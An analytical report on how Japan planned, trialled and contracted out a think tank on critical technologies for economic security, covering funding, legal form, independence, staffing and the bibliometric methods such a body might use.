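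The second vision, of August 2023, came after that presentation, so GRIPS could more plausibly have influenced it. Ministers wanted its additions to strengthen cyberspace, biology, and energy, materials and manufacturing in particular, according to the Cabinet Office's outline. GRIPS had called for more work on cybersecurity, biotechnology and advanced materials the previous October. But the planners had already written in the first vision that cyberspace and biology needed further study, so if GRIPS influenced the second vision, it was most likely on materials.

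Two of the additions also resemble the cybersecurity team's proposals. The draft list included highly secure encryption based on quantum technology and the use of AI to detect cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press's *経済安保強化へ23技術追加 AIによる偽情報検知も* (2023). However, encryption that uses quantum technology is different from post-quantum cryptography, which protects ordinary computers against attacks by quantum computers.

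The Cabinet Office measured the project's results generously. In its budget sheet for the following year, *令和5年度行政事業レビューシート* (2023), it planned to count K Program projects in cyberspace and biology as outcomes, because GRIPS's fiscal 2020 case study had covered those areas. The count was still zero, but officials expected to record the first outcome in July 2023, when they would choose a contractor for a project on hybrid clouds, which combine an organisation's own computers with outside services. Under this method, the Cabinet Office would credit GRIPS with the project whether or not anyone had used its analysis.

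### Money for one year at a time

The Cabinet Office had asked for 803 million yen for fiscal 2022 and received less than half of that. It did not spend all the money it had:

| Fiscal year | Granted (million yen) | Spent (million yen) | Share spent | Passed on to subcontractors (million yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 300 | 176.8 | 59% | 98.5 |
| 2022 | 352 | 286.4 | 81% | 102.0 |

The office said the pandemic had kept GRIPS from doing some of the planned work in 2021. This is plausible because the project depended on meetings and foreign partners.

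Over the two years, at least 161 million yen, more than a third of all spending, went to foreign organisations. GRIPS's own staff costs came to about 119 million. In fiscal 2022 GRIPS paid 36 million yen to RAND, 27.4 million to the consultancy Orbis Operations and 26.6 million to MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. The Japanese data company Astamuse received 12 million. The 2021 subcontractors are not named in the budget sheet, but four were foreign organisations, which together received about 71 million yen.

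Most of these contracts were for information about technology and security in other countries, which foreign analysts may well be best placed to supply. But the trial was also supposed to build expertise in Japan, and a purchased report does less for that than two years of work by Japanese analysts.

Hiring such analysts was difficult. GRIPS needed specialists who understood both security and science, as well as administrators who could plan projects and manage a budget with the government. It concluded that good people would come only if the think tank would last for some time instead of depending on single-year projects. Few researchers will leave a secure post for a project that may end the following March. GRIPS also wanted a permanent body to have a mandate to look five, ten or fifteen years ahead and some freedom to choose its own work.

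The loose network of outside experts got a better review. At the November 2022 meeting, a member of the Cabinet Office's new panel on the think tank said the network had been able to do much of the research. The same member thought the think tank would also need several star researchers, like those at foreign think tanks, to attract contacts and hold the network together. Another member wanted a standing group of leading scientists whom officials could consult informally.

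GRIPS also admitted that it had published too little about the project. This was a practical problem as well as one of public accountability, because GRIPS believed a think tank that shares nothing will not receive enough information in return.

GRIPS proposed a training course of fifteen 90-minute sessions for younger and mid-career officials, who could go on to a master's degree or a doctorate. The course would combine science policy, security and data analysis. GRIPS acknowledged that the subject was changing too quickly for a fixed curriculum.

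### Three possible think tanks

The Economic Security Promotion Act became law a little over halfway through the trial and created a role for a think tank that the original plan had not foreseen. GRIPS responded with three possible scopes for a permanent body:

1. A **safety and security think tank** would cover the whole original subject, including disasters and support for start-ups.
2. An **economic security think tank** would concentrate on threats from outside the country. It would study supply chains as well as advanced technology, with autonomy and indispensability in mind.
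3. An **Article 64 institution** would do only the research on specified critical technologies that the prime minister can commission under the Act.

The three think tanks would respond differently if a foreign government stopped exporting an ingredient for antibiotics. The second would look for other suppliers and study the effect on hospitals. The third would become involved only if an advanced technology was at stake, such as a new way to produce the ingredient. The first would take an interest in both the supply problem and the technology, but it would also have to deal with other risks, such as earthquakes.

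GRIPS did not choose between these scopes or conclude that Japan had to create a new organisation. It thought an existing body could take on the first or second scope and do the Article 64 work on commission. If no suitable body was available or willing, a new organisation built around the third scope was an option, and GRIPS thought it could start small. The eventual split between ICETS and the think tank at RIETI resembles a division between the last two scopes.

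Members of the November panel also disagreed with the narrow view, but on different grounds. One wanted the think tank to cover defence and military technology. The 2021 expert report had not settled whether it should.

### Why the think tank missed its 2023 date

In its 2022 budget sheet, the Cabinet Office still planned to end the trial in March 2023 and open the full think tank in the following fiscal year, and it requested no more money for the trial. By 29 November 2022, the problems with the think tank's role, legal form and staffing had led the Cabinet Office to set up the panel instead, according to the founding notice. While discussing the results with the organisations concerned, officials found that more study and coordination were needed, according to the 2023 budget sheet.

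Without a decision on the think tank's scope, nobody could say which specialists it needed or how much secret information it would handle. It also could not offer those specialists a career until it had a legal form and stable funding. As a research contractor, GRIPS could point out these problems but had no power to settle them. The Cabinet Office had used the trial to find out what to build, and GRIPS replied that the state first had to set out a schedule and decide on security rules, staffing, publication and possibly a special law.

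It was also unclear who the client would be. At the March 2023 meeting, one panellist said that the think tank should take its orders from someone who understood national policy as a whole, not from particular ministries. Another warned that its advice would have no effect unless officials intended to use it. Better research by GRIPS would not have solved either problem.

The original timetable had left little time for any of this, even before the Act changed the legal basis. Two of the panel's eight members, Shiraishi and Sunami, were reviewing a project they had helped to run. The panel also heard competing ideas from JST and the Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所).

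The Cabinet Office completed a basic design on 7 April 2023, a week into the fiscal year in which the think tank was supposed to open. The legal form was still undecided. The project had 171 million yen for that year, about half the previous budget, to prepare for the founding, train people and keep the trial's research up to date.

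## 2023 to mid-2025: the plan for a body created by law, and the preparatory work

The Basic Design of 7 April 2023 was the Cabinet Office's attempt to settle what the trial had left open. In eight pages, the Cabinet Office gave the think tank three missions:

1. become able to advise the K Program and accept Article 64 commissions;
2. develop new methods of analysis and train people on the job;
3. build a research network with organisations in Japan and abroad.

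This is close to the narrowest of the three scopes that GRIPS had described. None of the missions includes earthquakes or ageing infrastructure, which had worried ministers in 2020. The office also put off any role in funding research or supporting start-ups, because it wanted the think tank to open soon.

Analysts would start with public sources and information from their contacts. Later they would work with Japanese embassies and get unpublished information from foreign governments. The office wanted the think tank to do the analysis itself rather than contract it out, a change from the trial, which had many foreign contracts.

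### Why a statutory corporation

The office then set four requirements for the organisation:

1. public standing, so that it could keep secrets and others would trust it with information;
2. flexible pay and hiring, so that it could compete for good people internationally;
3. governance that reflects the government's wishes;
4. freedom to run its own projects and to work for clients other than the government.

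It concluded that the think tank should be a statutory corporation. Less than four weeks earlier, in a draft of 13 March, the Cabinet Office had still allowed for a unit inside the government and had called public standing and outside clients only "desirable".

The reasoning is mostly sound. A government unit would struggle to offer flexible pay, because civil servants are on fixed scales, and it could hardly sell studies to companies. A private association could easily do both, but the government would have no automatic role in running it. If the body is a statutory corporation, the Diet can write the combination of flexibility and government control it wants into the law.

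The office did not choose which kind of statutory corporation the think tank would be. In some kinds, a minister sets goals for several years and the corporation plans how to meet them. In others, the corporation draws up a plan and budget every year for the minister to approve. In either case, the government would have a say in appointing and dismissing the think tank's leaders, and would approve its long-term plan.

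This differs considerably from the 2021 expert report, in which a supervisory board of outside experts was to protect the analysts' independence. The Basic Design includes no such board. Analysts could still choose some of their own research, but the office added that this work also had to serve policy, not just be good research.

### Secrecy and the need to publish

The Cabinet Office considered three ways to stop staff from leaking secrets:

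- a confidentiality clause in their contracts;
- a legal duty with penalties that applies only to certain tasks, such as Article 64 research;
- a legal duty with penalties that applies to the whole organisation.

The Basic Design applied the duty of confidentiality to the whole organisation because the think tank was expected to hold closed talks with foreign governments and public think tanks. For example, an analyst might visit a foreign navy laboratory for an Article 64 study of underwater sensors. The Act covers the secrets she learns through that study, but it may not cover a problem with satellites that her hosts mention over lunch, and they can hardly be expected to know the difference. A duty on all staff removes this difficulty. Such a duty requires a law, so the need for it is probably the strongest argument in the Basic Design for a statutory corporation.

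I don't think secrecy settles the matter, though.

A foreign partner will also want to know who has vetted the staff. The office's March draft had listed other ways to earn trust: officials could collect the information themselves, or the state could vouch for the individuals who need it. American practice is closer to vouching. KPMG Azsa, an accounting firm that worked for the Cabinet Office, found that RAND, MITRE and Orbis Operations, all private, require security clearances for some posts. In May 2024 the Diet passed a law on clearances for economic security information. It also covers company employees, so Japan now has a similar way to vouch for private staff.

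Secrecy also makes recruitment harder, since researchers build careers on publications. The March draft sorted information into four classes: what the think tank must not release, had better not release, may release and should release. In the Basic Design, the office asked for a publication policy along these lines, with test cases for freedom of information requests. It also wanted contracts of three to five years. It repeated GRIPS's point that an institute has to share information to receive any.

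Such a policy works well for an overview of battery research. It helps less when an analyst discovers that an important radar part comes from a single foreign factory. That finding may be the best work of her career, but it would also be useful to a hostile government. The office wanted the policy to protect researchers from unfair disadvantage, but universities make their own hiring decisions and cannot give much credit for a paper they are not allowed to see.

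### A budget in two layers

The state would pay for nearly everything. The lead ministry would cover the core costs: management, training, basic analysis and the think tank's own research. Any ministry that wanted a particular study, including one under Article 64, would pay for it separately.

Suppose the core costs are 500 million yen a year. The coast guard orders a study of underwater drones for 40 million yen, and the health ministry orders one on antibiotic ingredients for 60 million. The think tank's income is then 600 million yen. If nobody orders a study the next year, it loses a sixth of its income but can keep its analysts. An institute funded only by commissions would have had 100 million yen in the first year and nothing in the second.

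This would have done much to solve the hiring problem GRIPS had with its single-year contracts. There was also a precedent in AMED, Japan's medical research agency, which already receives money from several ministries. The office worried that having several funders could make the work rigid, and wanted the ministries to agree on the long-term plan beforehand.

A successful think tank might instead come to rely too heavily on commissions. If commissions in the example grew to 300 million yen and the government cut core funding to 300 million, total income would be unchanged, but half of it would come from answering ministries' immediate questions. Research with a ten-year horizon would probably suffer first.

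### Rehearsals on food and cybersecurity

A law takes longer than a registration, so the Cabinet Office started preparatory work in the meantime. In May 2023 it set up a small office for technology analysis within its science secretariat, as the core of the future think tank. After a competition, the Cabinet Office then divided the fiscal 2023 work among three contractors:

| Work | Contractor |
|---|---|
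| Finding out what Japan needs | Chuo University |
| Surveying technologies | Keio University |
| Analysing international politics | Keio University |
| Ranking technologies and recommending policies | Chuo University |
| Comparing legal forms, preparing the founding, running the network | KPMG Azsa |

The two universities practised on food security and cybersecurity. On food, for example, Chuo might find that farmers would run short of imported fertiliser in a crisis. Keio would look for technologies that could help, such as microbes that take nitrogen from the air, and work out how an export ban might unfold. Chuo would then rank the technologies and suggest what the government should do about them.

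Keio used documents and interviews. Its January 2024 progress report concentrated on a framework for judging new technologies, with food and cybersecurity as test cases. All three contractors presented their final results on 28 March 2024. The published comments from that meeting are about methods, and none mentions a technology that either university had recommended. One adviser had said in January that the aim that year was to run through the whole process, not to produce finished advice. That was realistic because there was so little time; KPMG Azsa's contract ran for less than five months.

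### What the operating board disputed

The advisers belonged to a ten-member operating board, which the Cabinet Office set up in October 2023 to check on the preparations. Shiraishi and Sunami, who had helped run the trial, were members again. Two others held posts at organisations that later won the tender to found the institute. The Cabinet Office kept the meetings closed but published papers and minutes afterwards, unless the chairman decided otherwise. The minutes do not name the speakers.

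Members disagreed most clearly about who should choose the critical technologies. At the first meeting, in December 2023, one argued that Japan had to decide which technologies to develop alone, which to develop with like-minded countries and which to leave to those countries. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, this member thought that only the government could make that choice, and that it needed better staff to do so. The minutes of the January meeting show that one member also wanted the think tank only to supply information, but another expected it to identify important fields itself, and a third saw no point in a think tank whose answers the ministries could have produced on their own.

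These views are compatible if the think tank proposes and ministers decide, but ministers would then need people who can judge the proposals. The Cabinet Office had asked the board how to make recommendations that influence the government. One member replied that the government should first settle how it would make such decisions.

Members also repeatedly criticised the choice of subjects. In December one wanted to consider AI, quantum computing and space before narrowing the list, and in March others still doubted that such narrow studies could show which technologies mattered. The objection is fair, because a study of food security can compare fertilisers with new crop varieties but cannot help ministers decide whether either deserves money more than a quantum sensor does.

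The board had several complaints about methods:

- Keio relied heavily on interviews, while foreign analysts also search large collections of data for promising technologies.
- Keio had listed criteria for judging technologies without explaining how to combine them into a decision.
- The contractors had too few technical experts.
- The study of needs looked at consumers when it should have looked at the state.
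- ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time, so analysts should check such tools before relying on them.

Members liked Chuo's account of food needs and its proposal to analyse large amounts of text by computer. But at the February meeting one member wanted the needs to be used to rank technologies, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. Another had said in December that the hardest part is finding Japanese companies willing to take up a technology, which matters because a technology does little for Japan's autonomy if nobody in Japan will manufacture it.

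### Five themes and a consulting firm

For fiscal 2024 the government doubled the budget to 350 million yen. The research contract went to Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which added AI, quantum technology and energy to the two existing themes. Part of the broad survey was carried out by CRDS, JST's analysis centre, which the government might have expanded instead of creating a new body.

CRDS compared 129 research areas. It measured countries' shares of papers and patents from 2014 to 2023, and scored each area from 1 to 5 on qualities such as novelty, dual-use potential and Japan's autonomy. It planned to select about 20 areas on each measure, then combine the measures to find, for example, important areas in which Japan depends on others.

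BCG began with threats and looked for technologies that could help against them in five to ten years or later. It then planned to sort these by what Japan should do:

- **Own** a technology if it is vital, or if it is fairly important and Japan already has a very strong position.
- **Collaborate** if Japan is good at it but cannot dominate, and partners can supply what it lacks.
- **Access** it from abroad if allies already dominate and extra Japanese spending would achieve little.

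An exception covers technologies dominated by countries outside Japan's circle of partners, where Japan may work with allies to catch up even from a weak position. The test closely resembles the three-way choice that a board member had described in December 2023.

By March 2025 BCG had identified 29 notable cybersecurity technologies, including post-quantum cryptography and decoys for attackers, both of which GRIPS had recommended in 2022. BCG and CRDS did not yet publish in the progress report which of the 29 Japan should own. They planned to hand their data, preliminary findings and a manual of methods to the new institute. A board member had asked for this kind of link in July 2024, warning against running contracts for a year without using the results to build the organisation.

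### Placements at RAND and the Hudson Institute

The Institute for Future Engineering, a private research institute, ran a programme to send young Japanese analysts abroad. According to its accounts, its fiscal 2024 contract was worth 67.9 million yen, about a fifth of the project's budget. The contract also covered proposals on the think tank's design, work on partnerships abroad and meetings of people who had worked at foreign think tanks.

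Before the programme began, a board member asked whether the participants were supposed to learn methods of analysis or to investigate how foreign institutes work. The member thought young analysts would suit the first purpose and experienced people the second. The Cabinet Office chose training for young people. In October 2024 it issued a second call for one or two candidates, which may mean it had not found enough people through the first. Two people went to RAND for six weeks in January and February 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's progress report.

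The office planned four places for fiscal 2025, and in July 2025 it invited applications for up to two at RAND and two at the Hudson Institute, a policy institute in Washington. Participants would stay for about eight weeks between October and February, choose their own research topic and have a mentor from the host institute, according to the flyer, 未来工学研究所's *海外シンクタンク研修プログラム 令和7年度 派遣者募集* (2025). Eight weeks is enough time to make contacts and see how a large think tank works, but very little to learn a method well enough to teach it to colleagues in Tokyo.

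### How the statutory form slipped away

In slides from December 2023, the Cabinet Office still presented the statutory corporation as its plan, but it also asked the board to discuss the best form for the organisation, which the Basic Design had apparently settled eight months earlier. At the February 2024 meeting, members warned that foreign models would be hard to transfer to Japan and asked which legal form would suit the country best. The published minutes don't record anyone defending the statutory form or proposing to give it up.

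KPMG Azsa had meanwhile compared the options. It rated legal forms on how much control they give the government and how freely they can set pay. Its symbols translate roughly as follows:

| Legal form | State funding | Government control of appointments | Flexible pay | Rules on misconduct and secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent administrative agency (such as JST) | strong | medium | medium | strong |
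| Special corporation | medium | strong | strong | medium |
| Authorised corporation | weak | strong | weak to strong | medium |
| General incorporated association | weak | weak | strong | weak |

The first three are statutory corporations. The general incorporated association, the form ICETS eventually took, scores well only on pay. A special corporation fits the Basic Design best by these ratings, although KPMG Azsa did not recommend any form.

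The firm also supplied arguments for the private form. It found that RAND and MITRE most resemble general incorporated associations, although the American government provides much of their money. It thought that large state funding probably needs a basis in law, but its own figures suggest that a small institute can rely on public money without a law of its own. The Japan Institute of International Affairs, a private foundation, received 740 million yen in subsidies in fiscal 2022, more than twice the think tank project's budget for fiscal 2024.

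Secrecy was the main reason for choosing a statutory corporation, but KPMG Azsa, which surveyed 15 think tanks through their websites, could not establish how any of them protected information. One board member asked for a closer look the following year, and another objected that some of the 15 had little to do with technology or economic security.

In the plan for fiscal 2024, the Cabinet Office again listed the best form of organisation as something to work out. By March 2025 KPMG Azsa had studied how universities are governed, which laws apply to them, and how the United States uses federally funded research centres run by universities, companies or non-profits. These subjects are much more useful to a government thinking of handing its think tank to outside organisations than to one drafting a law.

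The board probably discussed the change in private. Its meetings in July 2024 and March 2025 each had a confidential item, and the minutes record only that officials presented papers and members exchanged views. The published documents give no reason for the change. The Cabinet Office may have wanted to avoid the delay of legislation, or it may have failed to win support for a new public corporation.

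### Criticism from outside

Ryo Hirasawa of the Institute for Future Engineering criticised the wider system in a series of lectures. He saw no great problem in how Japan makes science and technology policy, through ministers, experts and the science council, but he considered innovation policy weaker. In *STI政策に関する「我が国の基本的課題のレビュー」(7)* (平澤, 2024), he called for a national strategy that ministries carry out together, led by an organisation in the Cabinet Secretariat that would also follow up the results.

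Hirasawa (平澤, 2025) was harsher about large projects, such as those costing 3 billion yen or more. He wrote in *STI政策に関する「我が国の基本的課題のレビュー」(13)* that politicians decide on them without proper deliberation and officials then supervise them loosely. The K Program, at 500 billion yen, is far above that threshold. Its technologies do pass through several committees, which partly answers his criticism, but the think tank that was supposed to give those committees independent analysis did not yet exist. Hirasawa's institute had an interest in the matter, since it earned money from the preparatory work.

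In a February 2024 review of its own policy work, the Engineering Academy of Japan complained instead that Japan had never had an organised forum where legislators and scientists' associations could exchange views freely. The academy had started holding such meetings itself. The planned think tank would not have filled this gap, because the Cabinet Office designed it to advise ministries, but a bill to create it would at least have given legislators a reason to debate what they wanted from scientific advice. Neither criticism seems to have received an official reply.

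## June to December 2025: the public tender and the winning plan

On 30 June 2025 the Cabinet Office invited outside organisations to set up and run the think tank. In practice this ended the plan for a statutory corporation, because a contractor can register a private body, but a statutory corporation has to be created by law.

The Cabinet Office's notice set few conditions for bidders. They needed the government's ordinary qualification for service contracts in the region around Tokyo, and could not be under suspension from the office's contracts. The notice had no requirement for experience in analysing technology or keeping secrets. Such requirements may have been in the detailed terms, which the office sent only to organisations that requested them.

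The office scheduled a one-hour briefing for 15 July, the proposal deadline for noon on 18 August and five hours of presentations for 27 August. Bidders had seven weeks to write a plan for an institute that officials had been working on for more than five years, which favoured organisations that already knew the project.

Officials had promised a result by mid-September but announced it on 5 December. They gave no reason for the delay in the two summary papers issued with the decision. Two weeks before the announcement, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Set Up 4-Div. Economic Security Think Tank* (2025) that the government wanted another think tank by spring 2027, apparently the one now planned at RIETI. It would have up to 50 staff and four divisions, covering information analysis, supply chains, technology management and risk assessment. Ministers may have wanted to settle how the two bodies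 would share the work before choosing a contractor, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

The summary papers also don't mention any losing bidders, so they don't show whether this tender attracted more competition than the earlier ones, in which GRIPS was the only applicant.

The contract followed on 19 February 2026, although the office had planned to start the project in January. It was worth 159,234,680 yen, according to the Cabinet Office's list of research contracts. The office recorded it as a negotiated contract despite the public tender. The Cabinet Office's list of negotiated contracts (2026) shows that this category includes competitions of proposals, because the office chooses the best plan rather than the lowest price.

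The entry has no end date, so the sum is not a reliable guide to the cost of the whole project. The fiscal year ended less than six weeks after the signing, and the money may have been mainly for preparations. In its summary of the winning plan, the office calls fiscal 2029 the "final year", which suggests it expects to support the project until March 2030.

### A research institute and two universities

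The winning group consists of the Institute for Future Engineering, the Institute of Science Tokyo and Hokkaido University. Only the Institute for Future Engineering appears in the contract list.

The Institute for Future Engineering is one of Japan's oldest think tanks and turned 50 in fiscal 2021. It relies largely on commissioned research for income and had 50 contracts that year, according to one of its annual reports. It had only 75 staff at the end of fiscal 2023, according to its *アニュアルレポート 令和6年* (2025), which lists 13 full-time research posts, including the president's, and more than three times as many part-time ones. If the new think tank reaches its target size, it will have more people than this founder.

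The institute knew the project very well from earlier work, which included advice on the best form of organisation for the new body. While the tender was open, it was also running the Cabinet Office's training placements abroad, and it scheduled an applicant briefing for 19 August, the day after its proposal was due.

None of this shows that the competition was unfair. A government that wants an experienced contractor will often choose one that has worked for it before. But a bidder that has advised on an organisation's design knows more about what the client wants than a newcomer can learn at a one-hour briefing. The size of that advantage depends on whether the other bidders could read the institute's advice before they wrote their proposals.

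The Institute of Science Tokyo is a national university, formed in 2024 when Tokyo Institute of Technology merged with a medical and dental university. In October 2025, before the tender was decided, Science Tokyo (2025) announced a partnership with GRIPS in research, education and administration. The partnership could be useful to the new think tank, since GRIPS had already designed a course for officials. The third member, Hokkaido University in Sapporo, is also a national university.

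Each partner is to lead one of three parts of the work: policy analysis and networking, training, and developing analysis tools. The Cabinet Office's chart of the group can be read in more than one way, so it is not certain which partner leads which part. 日本時事新聞 reported that Science Tokyo leads the analysis and networking, Hokkaido the training, and the Institute for Future Engineering the tools.

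That division would be strange, because all the planned courses are at Science Tokyo. It would also put the Institute for Future Engineering in charge of software, although it has done policy research for half a century and already manages the contacts with RAND. More plausibly, it leads the analysis and networking, while Science Tokyo leads the training and Hokkaido the tools. Whoever leads the analysis will have the most influence over ICETS's advice.

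### More than 100 people, many of them shared

Under the plan, the think tank would advise on science strategy and on which technologies Japan should develop first. It would start with AI, quantum technology and similar fields, extend to others that matter for economic security, and add themes every year. The contractors also want to build a data platform for the analysis and to be ready for commissions under Article 64.

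They expect to have more than 100 people for this by fiscal 2029, which is more than either CRDS or TSC had in 2021. But the figure includes people who also have another job, and the published summary does not count them separately from the full-time staff. For example, 20 full-time analysts and 80 professors who come in one day a week would count as 100 people but do the work of 36 full-time staff.

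Sharing researchers is a sensible response to the recruitment problem that GRIPS had described. Under a "cross-appointment", a researcher can keep a university post and divide working time between two employers. The contractors also promise high pay that reflects each person's intellectual contribution. However, a professor with students and a laboratory may find it hard to answer a ministry's question within days, and a team of cross-appointed researchers needs a fairly large full-time core to keep the work moving.

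The training will come too late to supply most of these staff. Science Tokyo is to offer a certificate course and apply for permission to open a degree programme, aiming for around fiscal 2028. If the first degree students started a two-year master's in April 2029, they would graduate in March 2031, a year after the "final year" ends. The think tank would also take students as interns and continue the placements abroad. At the 2025 rate of up to four people a year, the placements would train no more than 16 people between fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2029.

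Most of the experienced analysts will therefore have to come from universities, companies and ministries. The think tank at RIETI will be recruiting at about the same time. Jiji Press reported that the RIETI think tank would also hire from the private sector and fill its senior posts with officials on loan. ICETS will have to compete with it for the same small group of people.

### Public money, for now

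The state is to fund the think tank at first. Later, the think tank could also accept donations and earn money from other ministries and from industry, including through Article 64 commissions. In its summary, the Cabinet Office listed securing "sufficient" funding and excellent staff among the things that still needed work. Both had already been problems in the trial.

If the 100 people worked half time on average, and a full-time post cost 10 million yen a year, pay alone would come to roughly 500 million yen a year. The Cabinet Office's budget for the entire project was 350 million yen in fiscal 2024. "High" pay would raise the total, as would secure computers and offices. The government can easily afford this, but it would have to spend considerably more than it has so far.

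The 2023 Basic Design made one ministry responsible for the core costs, but the summary of the winning plan contains no such commitment. If public money shrinks after March 2030, the think tank will need either customers in industry or many more commissions from ministries.

Company funding could influence the think tank's advice to the government. A battery maker might pay for a study of battery technology, which the analysts would then use when advising the government on what to fund. Even if the study were honest, the company would have influenced which subject the analysts know best. The think tank could refuse work from large companies, as some American organisations do, but that rule would be hard to keep if it were short of money.

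### Offices and computers

The Cabinet Office wants an "off-campus" structure, in which the think tank is physically and technically separate from its contractors. According to the Cabinet Office's project summary, this should protect the think tank's autonomy and information. But the planned main office is on Science Tokyo's Ookayama campus, and staff would use rooms on the university's Yushima campus for roughly the first year. Only a smaller office, near the government district of Kasumigaseki, would be outside the university's campuses.

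This is not necessarily a contradiction, because a locked floor with its own network can be more secure than a badly run office across town. The contractors plan to follow the government's common security standards, have their own system for checking users' identities, and use a "zero trust" network. Older networks often let anyone who gets past the outer defences move around freely, because they treat everyone inside as safe. A zero-trust network checks the user and the device at each request, so a thief who took over the laptop of an analyst working on batteries still could not open the files on radar.

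Such a system does little to stop an analyst who is allowed to read the radar files from discussing them in the university canteen. The think tank will need both secure computers and staff who keep information confidential before it can take commissions under Article 64.

### How independent would it be?

The Critical Technology Strategy Steering Board (重要技術戦略ステアリングボード), with members from the government, the contractors and the think tank, is to discuss the think tank's main policies. It also discusses candidates for director before the contractors appoint one, but for this task the Cabinet Office mentions only government representatives and the heads of the contractors. Leaving out the think tank would make sense, since a director should not help choose a successor, and the first director had to be found before the think tank existed.

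The contractors make the appointment, so the government formally has less power over it than it would have had under the Basic Design. The think tank may also look for other clients, and if it found enough, it would depend less on the Cabinet Office.

The government's real power over the institute comes from funding. Suppose the analysts concluded that a drone technology with K Program funding had no future. No minister could order the director to change the report, but officials on the board could argue for different themes the following year, and the Cabinet Office could decline to pay for more work. They would not need to make threats, because a director responsible for 100 salaries would already know this. A statutory corporation would also depend on public money, but the government would need the Diet's consent to abolish it, whereas a contract expires on its own.

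The contractors are in a weak position to protect the director. The Institute for Future Engineering needs new commissions every year and has worked for both the Cabinet Office and the education ministry. Science Tokyo has much more at stake. In January 2026 the education minister selected it for support from a 10 trillion yen university fund. It was due to receive about 12.4 billion yen for the first year, according to Jiji Press's *Ministry OKs Institute of Science Tokyo’s Enhancement Plan* (2026), nearly 80 times the value of the think tank contract. Cabinet Office slides show that the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation had told the minister it had no objection. The council's staff work in the same secretariat that pays for the think tank.

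A critical report on drones is very unlikely to lose the university this money, because the education minister decides on it using criteria such as research strength, finances and governance. But a university president who is negotiating a 25-year plan with the government seems unlikely to start a dispute with it over someone else's report.

Independence from the universities is a separate problem. A physicist might spend half the week in a quantum laboratory at Science Tokyo and the other half judging whether quantum sensors deserve public money. She probably knows the subject better than anyone the think tank could hire full time, but her laboratory would benefit if she said yes. Separate offices and computers don't remove this conflict of interest, because she holds both jobs.

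The think tank could keep her out of funding recommendations in her own field and ask her only to explain the technology. It could also have someone from an unconnected university check the conclusions. The 2021 working group had wanted to screen staff on loan for conflicts of interest, and shared staff need screening at least as much. But stricter separation would reduce access to university researchers, which is the main advantage of having universities as founders.

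Having three founders may help a little, because Hokkaido has no obvious reason to support a recommendation that benefits only laboratories in Tokyo, and the Institute for Future Engineering has no large laboratories to promote. But all three might favour more public research spending, leaving the government officials as the only sceptics on the board on that question.

The most important omission from the new board is outside members. The 2021 design had relied on a board of outside experts, but the Cabinet Office lists the client, the founders and the institute for the new one, and all of them have an interest in the results. The office also did not explain in its two summary papers how the board would settle a disagreement, who could dismiss the director, or whether the think tank could publish a finding that a ministry disliked.

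The plan probably protects a study's conclusions better than it protects the choice of topics. Officials would find it embarrassing to interfere with a finished analysis, especially if several universities knew what was in it. Influencing the list of themes is easier and looks like ordinary planning. The contractors have also promised to take the government's needs into account, with good reason, because nobody would use reports that ignored them. But the director could raise awkward questions much more freely if some of the money did not depend on the ministries approving each theme.

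## How critical technologies and supply chokepoints are identified

ICETS has not published a method of its own. The trial gives the clearest hint of what it might do. In its October 2022 slides, GRIPS suggested finding out where the researchers behind each technology work, by combining databases of papers, research grants and patents with commercial data on venture capital and crowdfunding. The more a technology and its researchers cluster in one country, the greater that country's "strength". GRIPS wanted to repeat the measurement the same way every year so that officials could see changes. It offered this as one option and warned that developing a method would not be easy.

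In their winning 2025 plan, the contractors promised tools and a platform to collect, store, analyse and visualise data, but the published summary lists no databases or indicators. The Cabinet Office said in November 2026 that ICETS would use AI to detect technologies at the first signs of their emergence, according to 日本時事新聞. ICETS is also meant to look for future chokepoints, meaning technologies or inputs that many others depend on and few suppliers can provide.

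Slides for the expert panel on economic security law show that the government, in its June 2025 innovation strategy, planned to draw up a list of critical technology areas with the help of ICETS and e-CSTI, a Cabinet Office database on science budgets and university research. The panel finished its list in January 2026, nine months before ICETS existed.

Foreign trackers give a better idea of how such analysis works. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, compares countries' research in 74 technologies, and Japanese planners already use its figures. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University maps research papers and the supply chain for advanced chips.

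### Deciding what belongs to a field

An analyst first has to decide which papers count as work on the technology, usually by using a list of search terms. A Cabinet Office document from the trial lists terms for health technology, ranging from narrow ones such as "3D pathology imaging" to broad ones such as "vaccine" and "biomedicine". A search for "vaccine" would return surveys of parents' attitudes along with research on new vaccines. The list also includes brain-computer interfaces, which were a separate field among the trial's 20, so one paper could add to a country's score twice.

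Analysts can measure these errors. Suppose a search finds 10,000 papers. Specialists read a random 200 and decide 150 belong to the field, so about a quarter of the results are irrelevant. They also check the search against 100 relevant papers they already know, and it finds only 60. Adding search terms would catch more of the missing 40 but would usually bring in more irrelevant papers.

Another option is to sort papers by journal. CRDS, JST's analysis centre, uses the database Scopus, which holds about 97 million documents and gives each one the subject codes of its journal. These codes work well enough for energy research as a whole but badly for a new kind of battery, because the papers may be spread over chemistry, physics and engineering journals.

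CSET's Map of Science partly avoids both problems by grouping papers by their citations. If 300 papers cite each other heavily and rarely cite anything else, they form a cluster, whatever terms they contain. An analyst still has to decide which clusters belong to "quantum technology", but the clusters themselves are based on what researchers read.

Companies often file the same invention in several countries, so CRDS counts "families" of patents that go back to the same original applications. A battery invention filed in Japan, the United States and Germany counts once instead of three times.

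ASPI's *Methodology* (2024) describes a dictionary of more than 2,000 institutions, which ASPI uses to combine different spellings of their names and follow mergers. For example, ASPI credits old papers from the engine maker Pratt & Whitney to RTX, the company that now owns it.

### A worked example

Suppose the analyst has settled on a field and collected 1,000 highly cited papers. Country A has 550 of them, country B 150, Japan 60 and eight other countries 30 each. Three simple measures describe the field:

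| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's share | 60 ÷ 1,000 | 6% |
| Leader's ratio to the second country | 550 ÷ 150 | 3.7 |
| Sum of squared shares | 0.55² + 0.15² + 0.06² + 8 × 0.03² | 0.34 |

Economists use the sum of squared shares to measure how concentrated a market is. The sum would be 1 if a single country had every paper, and 0.09 if all eleven countries had equal shares. For this field it is 0.34, about what it would be if three countries had equal shares and the rest had none. Because the shares are squared, the largest one dominates the sum. Country A contributes 0.30 of the 0.34, and Japan could double its output at the expense of the smallest countries without changing the sum much.

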